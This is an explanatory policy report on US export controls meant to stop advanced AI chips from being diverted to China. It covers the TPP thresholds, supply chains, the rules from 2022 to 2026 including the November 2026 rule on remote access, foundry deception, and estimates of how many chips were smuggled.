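# Preventing the diversion of AI chips: agreements, tracking, company controls and enforcement

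## Export controls on AI chips and the chain through which the chips are sold

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, to China and a number of other countries. Some of these chips still reach barred buyers through resellers, shell companies and data centers in third countries. *Diversion* means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that the law does not permit, usually after a sale that looked lawful.

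People disagree about who can stop the diversion of AI chips, and how. Governments could agree to police the trade on their own soil. Chip makers could make it possible to locate a chip after its sale, and sellers could question their customers more closely. The United States could spend more on investigators and seek heavier penalties. These proposals rely on different people, such as a customs officer in Malaysia, an engineer at Nvidia or a compliance manager at a distributor, who see different parts of the trade and have different reasons to care about it. It therefore helps to begin with the export rules and how a chip gets from its designer to the data center where it runs.

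### Which chips the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on civilian goods with military uses, sorts AI chips mainly by one number: total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

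MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and running a neural network consists mostly of repeating this step. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets, by industry convention, count each step as two operations. The result can therefore usually be calculated by multiplying the datasheet's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

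Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. This is the "dense" figure, which excludes the speedup from skipping zeros. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the most strictly controlled class. A chip that performed half as many operations on 16-bit numbers would have the same TPP. Analysts often state quantities of computing power in H100-equivalents.

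If the rule used TPP alone, a maker could sell many small chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to combine. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the strictest class if its density is at least 5.92. A second controlled class covers chips below that density with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a law firm's summary, describes this class as less advanced but still useful for training in data centers. Chips with a TPP under 4,800 fall outside both classes if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers.

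The same controls apply whether the maker sells the chip as a graphics processor, a tensor processor or a custom accelerator. They also cover computers that contain such chips, which matters because AI chips usually reach their users inside servers. TPP does not account for memory, on which real performance depends heavily. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), when the agency moved in January 2026 to case-by-case review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, it set a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as a TPP ceiling of 21,000.

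### How far US law reaches

BIS administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its basic tool is the license, which is government permission for a particular shipment or transfer. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, whether a seller needs a license depends on how the regulations classify the item, where it is going, who will use it, and what they will use it for. BIS presumes that it will approve applications for some destinations and refuse them for others, and it decides the rest case by case.

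Even when a destination requires no license, a seller may need one because of who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations to which sellers may not send controlled goods without a license. In most cases the requirement covers everything under the EAR, including ordinary consumer goods, and BIS generally presumes that it will deny applications. For years the requirement applied only to organizations named on the list, so it did not cover their subsidiaries under other names. In September 2025, BIS's *News and Updates* announced that the requirement would extend to any company at least half owned by listed organizations. Six weeks later BIS (2025) suspended the extension until November 9, 2026, unless it chose to prolong the suspension. Covering companies by ownership matters a good deal because forming a new company is one of the cheapest methods available to smugglers.

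The Export Administration Regulations distinguish between exports, in-country transfers and reexports. If a firm in California ships a server to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, that is an export. If the buyer then sells the server to another company in the city, that is a "transfer (in-country)", which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines as any change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the second company sends the server on to Shenzhen, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. Each step may need its own license, and whoever takes the step must get any license required, whether or not they are American. A shipment from California to China by way of Malaysia counts as an export to China.

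The US government claims this authority over sales between two foreign companies on two grounds. The first is that goods of US origin remain under the EAR wherever they are and, BIS holds, however many times they are resold. This does not cover most of Nvidia's AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. For these, BIS relies on a second ground, the foreign direct product rule, which gives the US jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American design software and machines. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to chips bound for anywhere in the world.

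Export controls still apply to a chip however many times it is resold, but BIS has limited ability to enforce them abroad, and compliance gets harder to check with every sale. BIS's regulations commit its officials to respect the host country's laws as far as they can when working abroad. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller by itself, but an arrest requires a Justice Department indictment and then extradition. They also think it may be impractical to track chips that a foreign company already owns unless that company's government cooperates, since investigators would need the company's records and perhaps access to its buildings.

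### From designer to data center

Nvidia designs its AI chips, and TSMC fabricates them. Each chip is then packaged with its memory, and a server builder such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE mounts it in a server, often with seven others. Avellar and Grunewald describe several routes from there to the customer. Some customers buy directly from the chip designer or the server builder. Others buy through distributors, which are wholesalers that usually sell to resellers rather than to end customers. There are only a few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but many resellers, which are mostly small and spread around the world.

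The chain ends at a data center. Its operator may use the chips itself, or it may be a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. A neocloud's customers may use the chips from another country without ever owning them, which is called remote access.

On the long route, each party deals with its neighbors and normally knows little about the rest of the chain. Nvidia knows which server builder took delivery. The server builder knows which distributor ordered the server and where to ship it. The distributor knows the reseller, and perhaps the name of the customer if the reseller supplied it. Only the reseller has dealt with the customer in person, and Nvidia is likely to know least about the reseller. After delivery, even the reseller knows little about what happens to the chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center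 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that exporters generally cannot see whether the company that received the chips passes them on. The operator of the data center knows whether the chips are in its racks, but if it has sold them, it is the party least likely to disclose the sale.

A direct sale removes several of these links, so the seller has much less excuse for not knowing where the chips go. The last link remains, because even a large customer with a real building can resell them.

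Businesses outside the sales chain, such as banks and freight forwarders (companies that arrange transport for other people's goods), sometimes have more revealing information about a transaction than the sellers do. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's review of recent prosecutions, describes a California company, ALX Solutions, whose operators allegedly sent chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The complaint alleges that the defendants listed such firms as the final recipients, and that the money came from companies in China and Hong Kong that the shipping documents did not list as recipients. A bank could see who paid and a forwarder could see where the boxes went next, but a chip maker two or three sales back would ordinarily see neither.

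The government's information about the chips is also incomplete. Exporters file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves the United States, and BIS and the customs service can search those filings. License applications add quantities and the names of intended users. But as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these records show what has been shipped to a customer over time, not what the customer still has, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory of installed chips. A resale between two companies in Malaysia produces no American export filing, though BIS can ask about the sale if it has reason to suspect one.

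Legal liability also weakens as the chips pass from seller to seller. Nvidia or a server builder is liable for what a reseller later does only if it had "knowledge" of the plan, a legal term that covers more than certainty. The reseller is liable for its own conduct, but it may be a three-person company that no longer exists by the time anyone investigates.

### The rules since 2022

BIS imposed the first controls of this kind on October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, and separately controlled goods for supercomputers in China. BIS aimed to slow China's military modernization, arguing that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems. It issued the rule before taking comments, reasoning that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers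 stockpile. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the rule, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or turn away lawful business to be safe. BIS disagreed that only specialists could follow the rule, but it did simplify the test for chips. The complaint has some merit because so many small resellers trade in these chips.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the TPP and density thresholds described above and extended the license requirement to more countries. From November 17, 2023, sellers needed a license for about 40 countries. BIS presumed denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and presumed approval for most other buyers. It also added a headquarters test, so a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs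 a license even for chips it plans to install in a country like Germany. Singapore and Malaysia were not among the 40, so a seller could ship H100 servers there without a license as long as it had no knowledge of a barred buyer or use behind the order. For those shipments, the control depended entirely on what the seller found out about its customer.

The Biden administration tried to close that gap in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide. The rule also put the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. As CSIS explains, it sorted countries into three tiers. Most fell into the middle tier, where each country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents, with more available to data centers that passed strict vetting. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents, did not count toward the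 cap. A cap limits how many chips can be diverted through any one country, even when nobody can identify the diversion. But CSIS doubted that BIS could administer the rule. A buyer who had used up its small-order allowance could have a second company order on its behalf, and BIS appeared to depend on buyers' own statements about what they had already received.

The caps never took effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that two days before that deadline, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI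 chip exports to foreign markets*. The text stayed in the regulations without effect for the next eighteen months, and exporters had to work out which older provisions still applied. BIS did not confirm until May 31, 2026 that the 2023 headquarters test remained in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

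BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a new rule that also restricts data centers abroad in renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, and the vetting program for data centers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also addresses the gap in Southeast Asia, but more narrowly than the old one did. Sellers now need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually prone to diversion, unless the recipient belongs to a US-based company and the seller files reports. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)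 counts about 45 countries that now need a license. BIS is more lenient with the United Arab Emirates, where it presumes approval for most buyers and requires no license for the government and companies that it has approved. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may still change the terms.

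## What counts as diversion, and whether renting chips abroad does

Diversion is moving a controlled chip to a new place, user or use without a license that the move requires. A reseller that sends a server containing these chips on to Shenzhen without the required license has diverted them, even if the server builder sold it in good faith.

A change of user or use can count as a transfer, so an owner can in principle divert a chip without moving it. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has applied that idea to data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

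### Chips that reach China without diversion

Some advanced chips are in China lawfully, under licenses that BIS considers case by case for less powerful chips, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. A chip that arrives under such a license is not diverted unless the buyer then breaks the license's conditions, for instance by passing the chip to a company that the license does not name.

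Other chips arrived before the rules covered them. The 2022 controls depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed two products for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections to stay under the limit. BIS dropped that criterion in October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), which brought both products under control. Companies that had already bought them could keep using them, but a resale is a new transfer, so today's rules apply to it. A photograph of Nvidia servers in a Chinese data center is therefore weak evidence of diversion unless it also shows which chips they contain and when they arrived.

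### When a customer deceives the foundry

In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Huawei was on the Entity List, and TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, which denied having done business with Huawei.

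This fits the wording of the definition, since a controlled product reached a barred user after an order that looked lawful. But it is worth counting separately from the smuggling of Nvidia chips, because a smuggler usually lies about who will receive a well-known product, while a customer who deceives a foundry lies about what the product is or whose design it is. Nvidia has no part in the transaction, so nothing it builds into its own chips could prevent it. Only the foundry and the companies that package its dies could notice the deception.

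Foundries may not notice when a chip they make exceeds the performance limits. In its January 2025 foundry due diligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why the earlier safeguards had fallen short. It had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Foundries also could not always check a chip's performance themselves, because their contracts might forbid them to study a customer's design file, and the file does not readily reveal performance anyway.

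BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. It now presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data center chip, and the foundry needs a license to ship it anywhere in the world unless it can overcome that presumption. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes several ways to do so. The designer can be one that BIS has approved, or an "authorized" designer that meets certain criteria. Otherwise, whoever packages the chip must verify its transistor count, and that packager must be either a foundry outside China and the other embargoed countries or a packaging company on BIS's approved list.

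To count as authorized, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent in China, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS meant this status to be temporary. It originally gave designers until April 2026 to apply for full approval, then extended the deadline to December 31, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

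The November 2026 rule is stricter. A foundry can no longer rely on the packager's transistor count if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of the roughly 45 countries that need a license for AI chips. Foundries also need a license to ship a controlled data center chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without full approval face immediate disruption. This is a considerable burden on an industry nobody accuses of supplying Huawei, but an earlier rule that relied on designers' own descriptions had already failed.

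Chips made through such deception still carry legal risk after they are sold. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that it presumes Huawei's Ascend 910 chips are covered by a ban on dealing in goods involved in a violation, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*.

### Renting chips before November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them, and for years BIS's published position was that renting needed no license. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology, and BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network involved none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

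That advice dates from a time when few people thought of cloud computing as a strategic good, and after 2022 it created an opening. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, and operators there built data centers to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the imported chips probably went on to China while others stayed and were rented to Chinese customers, and the import figures don't separate the two.

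The AI Diffusion Rule restricted rentals indirectly, through its control on model weights. It presumed that some rentals to Chinese companies would end in an illegal export of the weights trained on the rented chips. BIS later stopped enforcing the rule, including this restriction.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS's new rule adds section 744.24 to the regulations. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a controlled AI chip, or a computer containing one, needs a license if they know it is going to a data center in any foreign country that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS expects suppliers to find out how the data center screens its own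 customers.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. National Law Review uses 15,832 as the TPP of an H100, which gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so 757 H100s fall just under the limit and 758 exceed it. Since most H100 servers hold eight chips, that is 95 servers. Newer hardware reaches the limit with far fewer units:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
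|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

This limit is low by industry standards. The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders was 26,900,000 TPP a year for each customer, more than twice this limit. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, whereas 95 H100 servers draw about one megawatt.

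The limit applies to the computing capacity available to these companies, regardless of how long they rent it. A Chinese company that rents 1,500 H100s for a month exceeds the limit, while one that rents 750 for two years does not, even though the second company gets twelve times as much computing. WilmerHale understands the limit to cover restricted companies' combined access at one data center. If so, ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 80 H100s there would together exceed it.

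Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. But the rule does not appear to add up what one customer rents from unconnected operators. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centers would have 3,500, and none of the five would exceed the limit. Splitting a large training run among them would be slow and awkward, but the company could run five smaller projects at the same time.

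The control also covers indirect access, where a data center's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or supplies models to one. Without a provision like this, a broker in Dubai could rent the chips and sell the results. But read literally, the words about supplying models could also apply to a European developer that rents 1,000 H100s and licenses its finished model to a bank in Shanghai.

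BIS allows no license exceptions under section 744.24 unless it provides otherwise, and it reviews applications case by case. It has not explained what would count in an applicant's favor. It can also tell individual companies in writing that a particular shipment needs a license.

#### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centers that were already renting more than the limit to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that nobody yet knows what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision on the ninetieth day.

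A restricted company may rent any amount of computing power without a license for a "commercial recommender system", software that only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. This covers an online shop's list of suggested purchases, but not a system that generates new text, images, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. The exemption may help social media and shopping platforms with Chinese parent companies, but they should be careful because Katten found that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts its text. Under the introduction, operators serving recommender systems need a license after 90 days.

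The exception is also hard to police from outside, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. BIS would be relying on the operator to notice the change.

#### Licenses for five countries

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within those countries, and it applies whatever the customer plans to do with the chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS will judge each application partly by how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for governments that tolerate evasion.

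To use the exemption for US-based companies, a supplier must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, and the model, TPP and quantity of the chips (National Law Review, 2026). This will give BIS a monthly record of deliveries to American-owned data centers in the five countries but, like its other export records, it won't show which chips are still there a year later.

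The exemption applies only to the five-country license. An American cloud company may bring 5,000 H100s into Malaysia with a report instead of that license, but it still needs a license under section 744.24 if it intends to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s, installs them in Johor and rents them all to a firm in Hangzhou. In 2024 most lawyers would have called this lawful. Today the seller needs one license because the chips are going to Malaysia and another because of the tenant. If the parties hide the tenant to avoid applying for the second license, they are diverting the chips, even though an inspector could still count all 2,000 in Johor. If the Hangzhou firm rents only 500 and the rest serve Malaysian customers, the rental falls below the limit and is not diversion. This form of diversion depends on quantity,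 unlike smuggling, where a single chip is enough.

The rules are clearer for a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The 2023 headquarters test applies wherever the subsidiary installs the chips, and BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. If it buys the chips through a front company to avoid the test, that is diversion to a barred user, even in a permitted place. The rules are less clear when Chinese founders move a company's headquarters to Singapore and leave no parent company in China. Section 744.24 bases the license requirement on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. But BIS also expects data centers to check whether Chinese persons own or control a customer, directly or indirectly, so that companies can't use restructurings and spinoffs to avoid the requirement. Holland & Knight interprets this as an expansive reading of "ultimate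 parent" that includes control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes companies that Chinese persons own or control as covered outright. Until BIS settles the point, a cautious data center will treat the relocated company as Chinese, though it could argue that Section 744.24 doesn't require this.

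The third case is a data center that changes customers. A Swedish operator buys 1,000 H100s for European clients, loses them two years later and signs a Chinese company instead. Nobody lied when the chips were sold. BIS treats the switch as a transfer within Sweden, so the operator needs a license before the new customer logs in, even if the operator bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original import. Without a license, the diversion begins when the new customer gets access. The original supplier's checks could not have revealed this customer at the time of sale. The supplier did nothing wrong as long as it made the proper inquiries and told the buyer that such a change would need BIS's permission, as the rule now requires for unlicensed shipments.

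### What BIS may regulate, and what Congress could add

The regulations may already have covered some rentals, but this is disputed. Since 2023, section 744.23 has required a license for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this phrase always covered data centers where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the total computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The test has no minimum size, so it could cover a data center that has 100 H100s and rents 60 to a Chinese firm, even though its total is far below 758.

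BIS's new interpretation fits poorly with what it wrote in October 2023. In the same rule that contained those words, BIS said it was worried about Chinese companies renting computing power and was still considering how to respond. Mondaq took this as an admission that the rules did not cover rentals. A narrower reading helps BIS a little, since a data center built mainly for one Chinese tenant might be "for" that tenant while ordinary cloud rental remained allowed. But BIS did not explain that distinction to the companies signing contracts at the time, and National Law Review regards the new interpretation as retroactive. Companies that followed the published advice have a fair complaint, and their chips should not be counted as smuggled.

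The new rule has a stronger legal basis where chips change hands or change use, because BIS has long had power over exports and transfers. It is weakest for chips that reached a data center lawfully before November 2026 and have served the same Chinese customer since, because nobody is exporting them and their use has not changed. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the required license would lift. In practice, BIS's leverage over such an operator may be its ability to refuse the next shipment, which matters more to a growing company than to one that already has all the chips it wants.

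The Remote Access Security Act would address this problem by amending the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS explicit authority over remote access through cloud services. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reported that the House passed the bill overwhelmingly in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November, and it will have to be reintroduced if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which makes it harder for the agency to argue that it already had this authority.

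With that authority, BIS could regulate the rental itself without having to treat it as a use of exported hardware. This might matter most inside the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, as National Law Review notes. Explicit power over remote access could close that gap, depending on the final wording and on whether BIS chose to use it. The Act would not set a limit on how much a company could rent, so BIS would still have to write and enforce a rule.

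### Whether renting defeats the purpose of the controls

The argument for treating rental like smuggling rests on the purpose of the controls. BIS justifies them by the danger that advanced computing will speed the development of weapons of mass destruction, enable serious cyberattacks or upset the military balance. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes BIS's stated aim of making it harder for companies from restricted countries to train advanced models. All these dangers come from what people compute, so possessing the chips matters only because it makes the computing possible.

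The next premise is that a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. The finished model, which is what BIS was worried about, is a file that the developer can copy to China over the internet while the chips stay in Johor. This is hard to dispute for commercial models. It is less convincing for military work, since a weapons laboratory would hesitate to send secret data to a foreign data center whose operator answers to American regulators.

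The argument also depends on rental being available on a large scale and replacing purchases that the controls prevent. Chip imports into Southeast Asia rose as sales to China fell, which fits this premise, but the figures do not show how much of the new capacity Chinese companies used. If the premise is right, a ban on sales that still allows rental does little more than inconvenience a Chinese developer. The developer may even prefer rental to smuggling, because the machines come with a warranty and renting them carries no risk of prison.

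An opponent can accept nearly all of this and still reject the comparison with smuggling, because rental can be stopped. A cloud operator can close a tenant's account in an afternoon, whereas a smuggled H100 works for its new owner until it wears out. The operator also has records of how many chips the tenant uses and for how long, which a government can request. In a crisis, the United States would much prefer Chinese companies' computing power to be in Malaysia rather than in China.

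These advantages depend on the operator, which may not know what its tenant is computing and has a commercial reason not to ask. The operator may also be part of the scheme. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. And if the account closes after training has finished, the developer already has the model. The power to cut off access is therefore much more useful against a company that needs the chips every day to serve its users than against one that needs them for a single three-month run.

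The other objection is commercial. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips keep writing software for those chips, and their fees pay for more Nvidia chips. The argument is that if the United States closes data centers abroad to these developers, they will spend the money on Huawei's products and help improve them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has some sympathy with this view. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it committed itself to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes. Even if the objection is right, rental gives Chinese companies the computing power that the controls were meant to withhold. Whether the commercial benefit justifies this depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are.

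BIS's policy falls between the two sides' views. It presumes it will refuse a license when a Chinese company wants to buy advanced chips, but it considers large rentals case by case and leaves most small ones alone. Treating rentals more leniently makes sense if renting chips is less dangerous than possessing them, and if BIS uses the licenses to require the monitoring that makes renting safer, but it is hard to defend if the two are equally dangerous.

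Restricting rental could also increase smuggling. National Law Review asks why anyone would have diverted chips into China when they could apparently serve Chinese customers lawfully from a nearby country. Operators who lose that option in February 2027 will have Chinese customers with unmet demand and, in some cases, idle chips.

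## How many chips are diverted, and the main cases

Nobody has directly counted the diverted chips, so every figure is an estimate. The most detailed comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This covers only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

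The report's figures imply that China had also obtained very roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips therefore made up about a third of the country's AI computing power on the median estimate, about a fifth at the low end of the interval, and more than half at the high end. The median estimate of smuggled computing power is also close to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, although the smuggled chips are surely scattered among many owners.

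### Counting chips as they leave and as they arrive

In principle, one can count smuggled chips either when they leave lawful trade or when they reach users in China. Epoch AI built a model for each approach and combined the results.

The diversion model starts from a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and news reports. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is higher because many of the chips are newer ones such as the B200, which counts as more than two H100s. The model reduces this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, it assumes between half and all of the servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it counts anywhere from none to all of 50,000 missing chips. It also applies a general discount of about 20% for inaccurate reporting.

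With the middle value for each of these, the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents shrink to about 150,000. The last step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

total smuggled = credible allegations ÷ share of smuggling detected

The published model runs many simulations with random values for each input, but this simple division shows how much depends on the detection rate:

| Assumed share detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
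|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full model's median estimate is about 530,000 diverted chips, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces nearly all of that range.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. The median is based partly on research that puts detection rates at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI also argues that chip diversion should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes that person's earlier deals. These comparisons are reasonable but limited, because nobody has audited chip buyers at random, the way tax authorities can audit taxpayers to estimate what they miss.

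Applying one detection rate to schemes of every size is also a problem. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents. If investigators are more likely to notice large schemes than small ones, dividing the total by a single rate overstates how many went undetected. But prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and they did not bring charges until March 2026, so even a very large scheme can apparently go on for a long time.

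The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Selling these chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025. Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI generally assumes between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, but allows for more in the months of 2025 when, according to the *Financial Times*, a single reseller sold almost $400 million worth. It then adds about a fifth for chips that never pass through a reseller. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

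The published estimate is a weighted average of random draws from the two models, with more weight on the diversion model because indictments give specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. Epoch AI explains that both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging draws from such distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, so the low end of the published range, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either model. The narrower interval is justified only if the two models' errors are independent, but both models rely partly on the same news reports. A cautious reader might put the low end nearer 200,000.

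### Earlier estimates and trade statistics

The resale model follows work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Part of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable because, for instance, two sellers might advertise the same servers.

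Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure to make an estimate for 2025. The table shows the median estimates and 90% intervals that Epoch AI reports.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
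| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

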